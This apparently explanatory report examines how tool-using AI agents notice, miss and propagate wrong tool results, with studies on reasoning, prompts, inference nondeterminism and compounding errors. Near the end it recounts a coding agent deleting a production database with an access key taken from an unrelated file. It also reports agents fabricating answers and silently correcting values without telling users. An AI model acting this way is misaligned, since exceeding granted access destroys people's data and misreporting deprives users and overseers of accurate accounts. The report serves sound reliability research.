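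Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than other kinds of errors, but their success in those cases was among the lowest. Some wrong numbers were harmless. For example, if a rule requires an average watch time of at least 60 seconds, it doesn't matter whether the tool returns 64 or 77. The researchers judged that the wrong value would change the result in 146 of the 167 cases, and leaving out the other 21 made almost no difference to the overall findings.

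Automatic checks also miss errors in text more often than errors in structured data. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested such checks on faults from real production incidents. The checks caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 in which the error was inside plausible text.

The position of the error mattered too. Agents noticed 26.4% of wrong values near the start of a workflow, 17.5% in the middle and even fewer near the end. But they succeeded more often when the error came late (39.5%) than when it came early (30.9%). An early error has more steps left to affect. If the shop's agent looks up the wrong customer first, every later lookup will concern the wrong person. The trend is uncertain because only 13 of the 167 cases were near the end.

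### Does reasoning help?

Two of the studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning more helps agents catch errors. Kraishan compared 450 matched pairs of runs with a fault and found that reasoning models noticed problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3 (16.6 points), smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.2 points), where it depended on the statistical method, and not significant for DeepSeek.

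Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents made up answers more often when they didn't write out their reasoning. The rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all runs with a fault, and from 38% to 52% in those with partial data. The share of correct answers didn't change, so the additional made-up answers came in cases where the agents would otherwise have admitted failure.

Kraishan compared separate models, and the ordinary ones could still write a few sentences before acting, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Kraishan's comparison also combined all four faults, three of which had an error message, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models are worse at noticing wrong values in particular.

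The studies also measure different outcomes: Kraishan's figure depends on what the agent wrote, and Kaynar and colleagues' on whether its final answer was true. A reasoning model that notices an error and works around it without saying so would lower the first figure and improve the second. Adeniji and colleagues found silent corrections, so models can behave this way, and it would fit with the reasoning models' tendency to change their next action. Kraishan's recovery rates don't rule it out, since they don't take false statements to the user into account.

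Yang and colleagues' results support this explanation. Like Kraishan, they compared separate thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3, the family where Kraishan found the largest drop in noticing. But they scored the final answers, and the thinking versions repeated plausible wrong values less often with all three tools. For the larger model, the rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with web search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with calculations.

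The studies therefore probably measure different things, and the evidence favours letting agents reason. The evidence doesn't suggest that reasoning models will give more warnings, so a shop that relies on its agent to flag suspicious amounts shouldn't assume a reasoning model is safer. Nobody has yet scored the same runs both ways to settle the matter. Reasoning can also cause false alarms. Some of the older models Sun and colleagues tested rejected correct answers because they had miscopied the equation while reasoning.

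### Prompts that ask for care

Several studies have tried the simplest remedy, telling the agent to be careful, with very different results. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on 400 tasks that required several tools, using a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover from them. Tao and Yin (*When Tools Silently Lie*, 2026) gave agents small tables to analyse and altered what the tools returned. In one example, the tool returned the right revenue but attached it to the wrong store.

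| Study and model | Instruction | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Correct answers | 46% | 81% |
| Kraishan, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Briefly check each result | Wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, four models | Report missing data and never make up a value | Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.7% |
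| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tools may fail, and here is how to recover | Success after a temporary silent error | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | Same | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Tao and Yin, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Check your first answer against the data | Success after a silent error | 89% | 90% |

Kraishan's added line may have failed because it was vague. It told the agent to check whether each result was what it expected, but an agent may have no expectation about the amount of an order. The standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so both groups had some warning. Kraishan suggests another reason. The models in *Tools Fail* judged a single result, while these agents had to check results in the middle of a task. The test covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is weak evidence about other models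 or prompts.

Zhu and colleagues' prompt was more specific and helped much more. Even with this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded in 77% of tasks without a fault, still failed in most of the cases that a silent error had spoiled. Zhu and colleagues used the prompt only in runs with a fault, so we don't know how often it would make agents doubt correct results. That risk is real, because the smaller models in *Tools Fail* rejected many correct answers after a warning.

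Kaynar and colleagues' honesty prompt, which had failed with partial data, lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

A stronger measure is to make the agent stop and think before it uses each result. Zhang and colleagues tested such a step, called State Checker, with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on about half of their cases. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, with GLM-5.2 doing so more than three times as often. Success rose much less, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it didn't rise at all. The step led agents to question values, but they still had trouble reaching a correct answer once they did.

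Sometimes a prompt to check results helps little more than a plain second attempt. When Tao and Yin ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again on the same task, without showing it the first answer or asking for a check, success rose from 89% to 100%. The tool had returned a wrong result only once, so the second attempt could get correct data. The comparison with the checking prompt is less clear than it appears in the table, because human annotators found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers from agents with that prompt. On the 20 tasks they reviewed, the checking prompt did as well as a second attempt.

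In a further experiment, Tao and Yin gave agents 24 tasks, twice each, and the tool returned either clean or wrong data the second time. With clean data, agents that started again were right in 48 of 48 cases, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. With wrong data, neither group got any answers right. If the bug in the shop's database is still there, a second lookup will return 6599 again, and the agent will need an independent source, such as the payment record, to find out that Anna paid $45.99.

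## Why can the same result be read differently on another run?

Suppose that Anna's message reaches the agent twice, and that the agent looks up the same orders each time. In one run it fetches the second page and refunds $75.99. In the other it stops after the first page and refunds $45.99. Such a difference can have four sources:

- The software that runs the model may choose words at random.
- Rounding in the model's arithmetic can vary with how busy the server is and what it has stored.
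- The provider may have changed the model or the serving software since the last run.
- The tool may return different data, or the same rows in a different order.

Setting the model to avoid random choices affects only the first of these.

### Random choice of words

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software turns the scores *z* into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which includes a setting called the temperature, *T*:

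*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example in which a customer service agent can begin in four ways, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
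| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs at a temperature of 1.0. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 tasks ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation didn't come from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments in the tool calls.

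The argument score divides the number of values two runs share by the number of distinct values across both. If one run refunds $45.99 on order 1042 and another refunds $75.99 on the same order, they share one value out of three and score 0.33. Arguments matched less closely when the request was ambiguous (0.52) than when it was clear (0.72).

Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because it didn't predict whether a task succeeded (*r* = 0.12), while variation in the choice of tools did. That conclusion may hold for search queries and message texts, which can differ without being wrong. It's a poor guide to refunds, where the arguments include the amount and the order number, and each usually has only one right value.

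### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random draws. *MemCode* (2026) put the same 1,540 questions to a system based on GPT-4o-mini six times at this setting, and the number of correct answers varied by up to 13. Some of this variation may have come from the model that graded the answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent runs, found that success rates varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures.

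The explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
- With the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

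Real models keep more digits than this, but they also add up thousands of numbers at a time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order changes between runs. Many people had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was identical every time. It traced the problem to the other customers:

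1. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive at that moment.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, work differently for different batch sizes. With many requests, one processor core can add up a whole sum. With few, it can be faster to split each sum among several cores and combine the parts.
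3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.
4. The scores of the possible next tokens change slightly. Usually this has no effect. But if the agent was almost evenly torn between fetching the second page and issuing a refund, the other option may now come out ahead, and at temperature zero the software always takes the leader.
5. The new token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so everything after it can differ too.

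The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests at the same moments, but a single user can't arrange that.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were identical.

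### Which words are most likely to change

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) measured the probabilities behind such changes. The researchers ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip. They put each test question in a batch with 1 to 15 other randomly chosen questions, and repeated every set-up 50 times with different accompanying questions. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged, so the model was always given the same preceding text.

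About 90% of the recorded probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The variation grew with batch size but was similar for all four models, all four chips, and versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The softmax formula explains the pattern. The scores varied about equally everywhere, but the same change in a score shifts the probabilities more when two tokens have similar scores. If only two tokens are possible and the gap between their scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while one of 99% rises to only 99.1%.

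This suggests that an agent will rarely give a different reading on another run when it can copy a value with near certainty. Its reading is more likely to change when it has to make a judgement, such as whether "A. Berg" is the customer who wrote in. However, the study tested exam questions rather than tool results, so applying its findings to order lists is an extrapolation.

When a model's text changes between runs, its final answer usually stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to a server at three levels of load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, or 2.5%. Llama 3.1 70B's text changed on 484 and its answer on 16. Overall accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points, so the changed answers would be hard to detect from the average alone.

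### Cached prompts and reduced precision

Most servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, so that they don't have to process an agent's growing history again at every step. This is called prefix caching, and it can also change the order of the additions.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) isolated the effect of caching. Open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters worked through 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The temperature was zero, and the server handled one request at a time, so no other requests could affect the batch. With caching off, every repeat matched in all ten configurations, down to the probability of each token, but many runs diverged when caching was on.

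The effect was larger in models with reduced precision. To save memory, operators often store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, the study compared runs with and without the cache:

| Precision of the weights | Agent tasks that changed | Single maths answers whose text changed | Median change in the gap between the top two scores |
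|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% | 0.14 |

The agent figures are averages over ten random orders of the tasks.

The change caused by the cache was 4.9 times as large on average at 3-bit as at 16-bit, while near-ties, where the model is almost undecided, were only about 1.2 times as common. More frequent near-ties alone therefore don't explain why the less precise model is less stable. The researchers then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their values almost unchanged but ran them through the 16-bit kernels. The share of tasks that changed fell to 33.4%, so most of the extra instability comes from the way llama.cpp calculates with 4-bit weights.

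The token still tended to change where the top two scores were nearly tied. With 4-bit weights, it changed at two of the three positions where the scores were less than 0.01 apart, and at none of the 8,038 positions where they were more than 3 apart. A gap of more than 3 means that the leading token was at least 20 times as likely as the next.

The gap between 3.5% and 37.4% in the 16-bit row shows how a small effect can accumulate over an agent's requests. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of tasks (1 − 0.965¹⁰) would have at least one change. This is only a rough comparison, because the maths problems and the agent tasks are quite different.

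Caching didn't make answers measurably worse. Across 1,300 comparisons on maths problems, it turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, which is consistent with chance. The agents solved too few of their tasks to show whether caching affected their success. The tests used small models on one consumer graphics card, and nobody has published the same measurement for large commercial models.

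### Changes to the model or its software

A provider can replace a model with a new version, move requests to different chips or lower the numerical precision while the shop's own code stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't protect against these changes.

In October 2025, a llama.cpp update added a second cache, which stores whole conversations, and enabled it by default. The documentation describes the setting, but an operator who had simply upgraded would have had little reason to look for it. *Same Request, Different Answer* repeated its 80 tasks with this cache on and off, keeping prefix caching on throughout. On the repeat, 31 tasks changed with the second cache on, compared with 1 with it off.

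Random draws and rounding make an agent's results vary from run to run, but its failure rate stays fairly stable. A model update can change the failure rate itself. If the shop measured its agent at 2% wrong refunds in October and the provider changed the model in November, the October figure may no longer apply, however many runs it was based on.

The harness can cause a similar shift if it adds something new to the prompt, such as today's date or notes from an earlier conversation. The model then answers a different prompt, even though the customer's message is the same.

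### Tools that return different rows

Tools also return different results from one run to the next, often for good reasons. If the shop issues a refund between two lookups, the second result should differ from the first. An agent can report different amounts in the two runs and still have read both correctly.

Two identical queries may return the same rows in a different order, because many databases guarantee an order only if the query specifies one. Kate and colleagues found that accuracy depends on where a record appears in long JSON, which suggests that reordering alone could change an agent's reading.

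When a list has several pages, an unstable order can also hide records. Suppose that the shop shows three orders per page and sorts the list anew for each request:

1. The agent asks for page one. The database happens to sort the orders as 1041, 1042, 1043, 1044, and the agent receives the first three.
2. The agent asks for page two. This time the order is 1044, 1041, 1042, 1043, and the agent receives 1043.

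The agent has now fetched both pages and seen order 1043 twice but never order 1044, so it refunds Anna $45.99 instead of $75.99. This is a source error, because even a careful reading of the two pages would not reveal the missing order, though the duplicate is a clue. Sorting by order number would prevent the error, as long as nobody adds or removes an order between the two requests.

A developer can check whether the tool caused a difference by saving one tool result and giving it to the agent repeatedly. If the refunds still vary, the cause is the model, its serving software or the harness.

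### What repeatable serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they omit some of the optimizations that make servers fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. SGLang, a widely used serving program, soon added a deterministic mode built on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). vLLM, another popular serving program, also has a deterministic mode.

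These modes are still slow. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues tested SGLang and vLLM on two models and found that the deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal settings. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

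Newer methods lose much less speed. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. When tuned for the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the normal settings. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, responses sometimes took about four times as long as with the right ones.

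Deterministic modes also don't guarantee identical scores for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and random seed always give exactly the same scores, however the server processes the request. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the cache and the way the server split up the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests in every category. A difference in scores doesn't always change the text.

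Someone who runs llama.cpp can remove part of the variation with little slowdown. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, turning off only the second cache raised the average time per request by 5%, from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Turning off all reuse raised it to 0.871 seconds. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't change these settings and has to expect some variation.

### How often two runs agree

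These effects add up in a working agent. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The runs used a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed seed, so random sampling probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Agreement was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, but only 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking version of Qwen3.

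The 63.3% agreement rate combines two comparisons. When all six models repeated the task with the same prompt, the runs agreed 58.3% of the time. Runs with and without an extra instruction to check results agreed 78.1% of the time. This second comparison covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which probably explains the higher rate. For the full group of models, 58.3% is the better estimate.

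Two runs can end in different states and both be correct. Runs count as different if any part of the environment differs, and the tasks included sending messages and filing support tickets, where more than one wording can be right. Two runs can also end in the same wrong state.

### The chance that every run succeeds

A shop handles the same kind of request many times, so it needs an agent that succeeds every time. As with copying a list of numbers, the chance that all *k* independent runs succeed is *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one does. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is:

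0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So there is a 41% chance that at least one of five customers gets a wrong refund.

Some benchmarks instead report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is 99.999% for the same agent. This is a reasonable measure for a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit a shop's refunds, because the shop can't pay five refunds and then keep only the best one.

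The formula *p*ᵏ applies to repeated runs of one task and can be badly wrong when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent always handles 90 out of 100 kinds of request correctly and always fails on the other 10. Its average is 90%, but it will get all five runs right on 90% of the tasks, not the 59% the formula gives. With a 90% average, the true figure can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, and finding it requires running each task repeatedly.

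Real models can get mostly the same questions right from run to run. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 0.3, averaged 80.5% correct. If each answer had independently had that chance of being correct, the model would be expected to give five correct answers in a row on only 34% of questions. It gave the right answer at least nine times out of ten on 80% of them.

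### Repeatable mistakes

On 18% of the questions, the same model also gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten. It was consistent on 98% of the questions, so almost all of its mistakes were repeatable. Smaller models were less consistent, but they also made repeatable mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave consistent answers to 79% of the questions, and 22% of all its answers were consistently wrong.

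Deterministic serving can't correct misreadings. If the model takes 4599 to mean dollars, it will offer Anna $4,599.00 on every run. Agreement between runs also doesn't reveal an error in the source.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If five runs on the same saved order list give two different refund totals, at least one total is wrong, and the shop can tell without knowing the right one. It should compare the refunds rather than the messages to the customer, because the final texts in Yagubyan's study were identical less than 5% of the time.

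Getting the same reading in five runs doesn't show that the reading is stable, since an agent that misreads a result in 10% of runs will still read it correctly all five times 59% of the time. Detecting rarer errors takes more runs. Runs made in quick succession may also agree more than runs made weeks apart, because the model version, server conditions and database are less likely to have changed between them.

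## How does one wrong reading become a wrong action?

A misread value does no damage until the agent uses it in a call that moves money or deletes data. Several steps that look sound can come between the misreading and that call.

### A wrong order number

To see this in the refund example, change one detail and suppose that the shop hasn't yet refunded Anne's order 1043. Anna asks for her money, and the agent mistakes 1043 for her unpaid order. It also has tools for looking up orders, payments and warehouse receipts, so the run might continue like this:

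1. The agent looks up order 1043 and receives a complete, correct record: $129.00, not refunded, customer number C-208.
2. It looks up the payment. Customer C-208 paid $129.00 by card, which matches the order.
3. It asks the warehouse whether the goods for order 1043 came back. They did.
4. It calls the refund tool with order 1043 and $129.00. The tool compares the amount with the payment, finds no difference and sends the money to Anne's card.
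5. It tells Anna that her $129.00 is on its way.

The agent made one reading error, before step 1, and read every later result correctly. Steps 2 and 3 didn't catch the error because both started from the wrong order number, so they confirmed only that Anne's order, payment and parcel belonged together. To catch it, the agent would have to compare the record with something that didn't depend on the order number, such as the email address Anna wrote from.

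In simulated customer service, Saeidi and colleagues saw agents base later calls on misread tool outputs even though the right information was still in their context. Zhang and colleagues found that agents succeed less often when a wrong value comes early, which is consistent with errors carrying over into later steps.

### Twenty readings in a row

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If it reads each result correctly with a probability of 99%, and the readings are independent, the chance of getting through 20 of them without an error is:

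0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 18% of such tasks would contain at least one reading error. The result is very sensitive to the accuracy of a single reading:

| Accuracy per reading | No error in 5 readings | No error in 20 | No error in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The independence assumption is doubtful because errors probably cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose that 90% of an agent's tasks involve short lists, which it always reads correctly, and the other 10% involve long lists, which it reads correctly only 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but about 91% of its 20-reading tasks will be free of errors, rather than the 82% expected if errors were independent.

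An early error can also make later ones more likely. This doesn't change the chance of an error-free task, which depends only on how accurately the agent reads when all its earlier readings were right. The formula should therefore use the agent's accuracy on those steps. An average over ordinary runs also includes steps that follow a mistake, where accuracy is probably lower, so using it would underestimate the chance of an error-free task.

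*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores each tool call twice, once in a clean context where all the earlier calls are correct, and once in the context the agent produced itself, mistakes included. The difference between the two scores shows how much earlier mistakes harm later calls, apart from any effect of the context getting longer. It also estimates how severe errors are and how well agents recover from them, but both estimates turned out to depend on the scoring rule instead of the data.

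An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake also seems to change over the course of a task. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tools, measured how often a model took a correct action immediately after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 40% at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. A formula that gives every step the same chance of failure or repair can't reproduce this variation.

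More than 82% of the refunds could be right, because an agent may misread a value it never uses, or correct itself later. If only half of the errors affected the outcome, about 90% of the refunds would be right.

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure distortion, which combines wrong facts with drift in meaning. They prove that total distortion grows in proportion to the number of calls, *T*, while random deviations are very likely to stay within a multiple of √*T*. With four times as many calls, the expected distortion is about four times as large, but the bound on the deviations only doubles. They conclude that it is enough to re-ground the agent (tie it back to its sources) about every nine steps.

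That may work for a research summary, where a little distortion is tolerable. But a refund depends on one order number, and in the example above the agent has sent the money by the fourth call.

### One wrong argument in the first call

Gurram, whose study of made-up tool results was discussed earlier, also measured how a single wrong value affects the rest of a task. Seven models, all now fairly old, did the same tasks twice at temperature zero, once normally and once with an error introduced by the harness. In the second run, the harness changed one argument in the model's first tool call to a wrong value in the right format before executing the call. For example, it replaced London with Manchester in a weather query, substituted another patient's number in a patient lookup, moved a date by 180 days, or swapped a drug for a related one.

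A program checked the executed calls, the changes they made and the values in the answer against the correct ones. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 18.4 to 25.5 percentage points). The change turned 286 right outcomes into wrong ones. Another 47 pairs went from wrong to right, presumably because runs vary even at temperature zero.

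The effect differed greatly between models:

| Model | Error rate, normal run | Error rate, altered call | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

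The last two models only look robust because they often executed no tool, which left no call to alter. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed none in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o mini executed none in 95. Across all the models, neither run executed a tool in 351 pairs, and both runs in each of these pairs counted as wrong. Without these pairs, the increase would be about 33 points.

The increase was even larger in pairs where the agent executed at least one call in the altered run and none failed validation. In these 376 pairs, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agent failed 67% of the tasks it had solved in the normal run. This group is less suitable for a causal estimate because Gurram selected it by what happened in the altered runs, but it is closer to the refund example, where every call succeeds.

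Agents seldom corrected their mistakes. In 157 of the 286 outcomes that turned wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, and in 135 of those the answer also failed the check of its values. The other 22 answers passed that check, so counting them as errors is arguably too strict. In another 39 cases, the agent refused to answer. Refusals also count as wrong, but a shop would much prefer a refusal to a refund for the wrong customer.

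The measured effect depends on whether the scorer has the right values to check against. When three language models judged the same runs by majority vote, the fault increased errors by only 2.5 points. These judges could compare each answer only with a task description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the fault. A search for words from the description found 3.2 points fewer errors with the fault, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain the right words.

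Gurram injected the wrong order number directly into the call and did not alter the agent's reading, so the experiment starts one step after a misreading would occur. It is good evidence that one such value can ruin a task and that these agents rarely went back. It doesn't measure how often agents misread results or how often a misread value ends up in a call.

Even as a measure of the damage, the figures could be too high or too low. Real misreadings may be harder to catch than altered calls. An agent that asks for London and receives a result for Manchester can notice the mismatch, at least if the result names the city, but an agent that has misread the order list asks for order 1043 and gets order 1043. On the other hand, Gurram always altered the first call, before the agent had received any result to misread. Real misreadings come later, when there are fewer steps left to affect.

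### Silent failures in a working system

An experiment ends when the agent gives its answer, but a deployed agent can go on passing along errors for weeks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 failures in a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026. It sent messages through WhatsApp and Discord, ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and mainly used the open model Qwen3-235B. The failures occurred between April 9 and June 2, and in each of them the automated monitoring showed nothing wrong for some time. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

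| Class | What happened | Incidents | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Correct code behaved differently on the production computer | 1 | Hours to weeks |
| Wrong assumptions | The code expected a file location or data format that didn't hold in practice | 4 | Days |
| Lost errors | A program swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 | Hours to days |
| Fabrication | The system turned an error or unrelated text into plausible false content | 4 | Hours to days |
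| Missed steps and blind diagnostics | Someone forgot a step in deployment, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | Up to 60 days |

Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class because the user receives a convincing story in place of an error. One case began with a single malformed character:

1. A nightly job was looking for common themes in about 290 notes. The character cut off one of its requests to a model.
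2. The request failed with an error message about bad JSON.
3. A logging function wrote the message to the channel that carried the job's results, so the job stored it as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. A model then had to connect the stored findings. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent this to the user as part of the usual digest.

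The first mistake here was in the harness, which delivered an error message as data. But the model also inferred more from the message than it supported, since the text still showed that a request had failed. The most important fix was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

In one case, the model received a correct list of research papers related to the user's project. It wrongly concluded from the list that the project had been released, and it announced a version number that existed only in internal notes. In another case, the assistant had stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. A user who trusts the agent can then carry out the wrong action themselves.

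Few of the 22 incidents were reading errors. The fourth fabrication came from an ordinary script that presented leftover headings as a weekly review. Most of the incidents that weren't fabrications involved faults in the software around the model. The audit by Singh and colleagues also found many more faults around the model than in its reading.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent saved a note in a file reserved for control signals. This made the model answer every message with a code that the system then deleted, so the user received no replies. In the longest, the operating system blocked backups to an external disk. It also blocked the tools meant to find the cause, and their empty output was recorded as normal in the diagnosis. Sethi and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which models take missing data to mean "none".

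A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, for example because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks caught almost none of them, partly because a failure that a test caught immediately would not have been in the study. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, though they would have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

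All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator, who was probably more attentive than most users. Claude helped to run the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and no outsider checked the classification. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are also missing, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

### A wallet balance and a deleted database

Public reports of agents doing serious damage often leave out the tool results, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misread one. An incident from February 2026 is unusually clear. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet that would often send coins to strangers online. When someone asked for about $320 for medical treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of a coin named after it and then checked its balance,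 which was 52 million coins. The agent mistook the whole balance for the coins it had just bought and sent all of it.

Most of the coins were a gift from the coin's creator and had been in the wallet for days. The agent had known this, but according to SolanaFloor, a crash wiped the conversation in which it had learned about them, and after restarting it recovered only its long-term notes. At the value in the title, $300 would have bought about 35,000 coins, so the agent overestimated its purchase by a factor of about 1,500.

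This was a reading error. The balance correctly showed what the wallet held, but not how much of that was new. The lost memory made the mistake possible, and a balance from before the purchase would have exposed it. A shop's agent could make the same kind of error by mistaking the total Anna has ever paid for the price of her last order.

In the best-known incident of 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms, on April 24. The company's founder, Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access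 key in an unrelated file and sent the delete command, and nine seconds later the production data and the backups stored with it were gone.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is right, the agent failed to request a result that could have corrected its assumption, rather than misreading one it had. But an agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. Neither Crane nor Railway reports how the agent got the volume's id, so we can't rule out that it misread a result at that earlier step.

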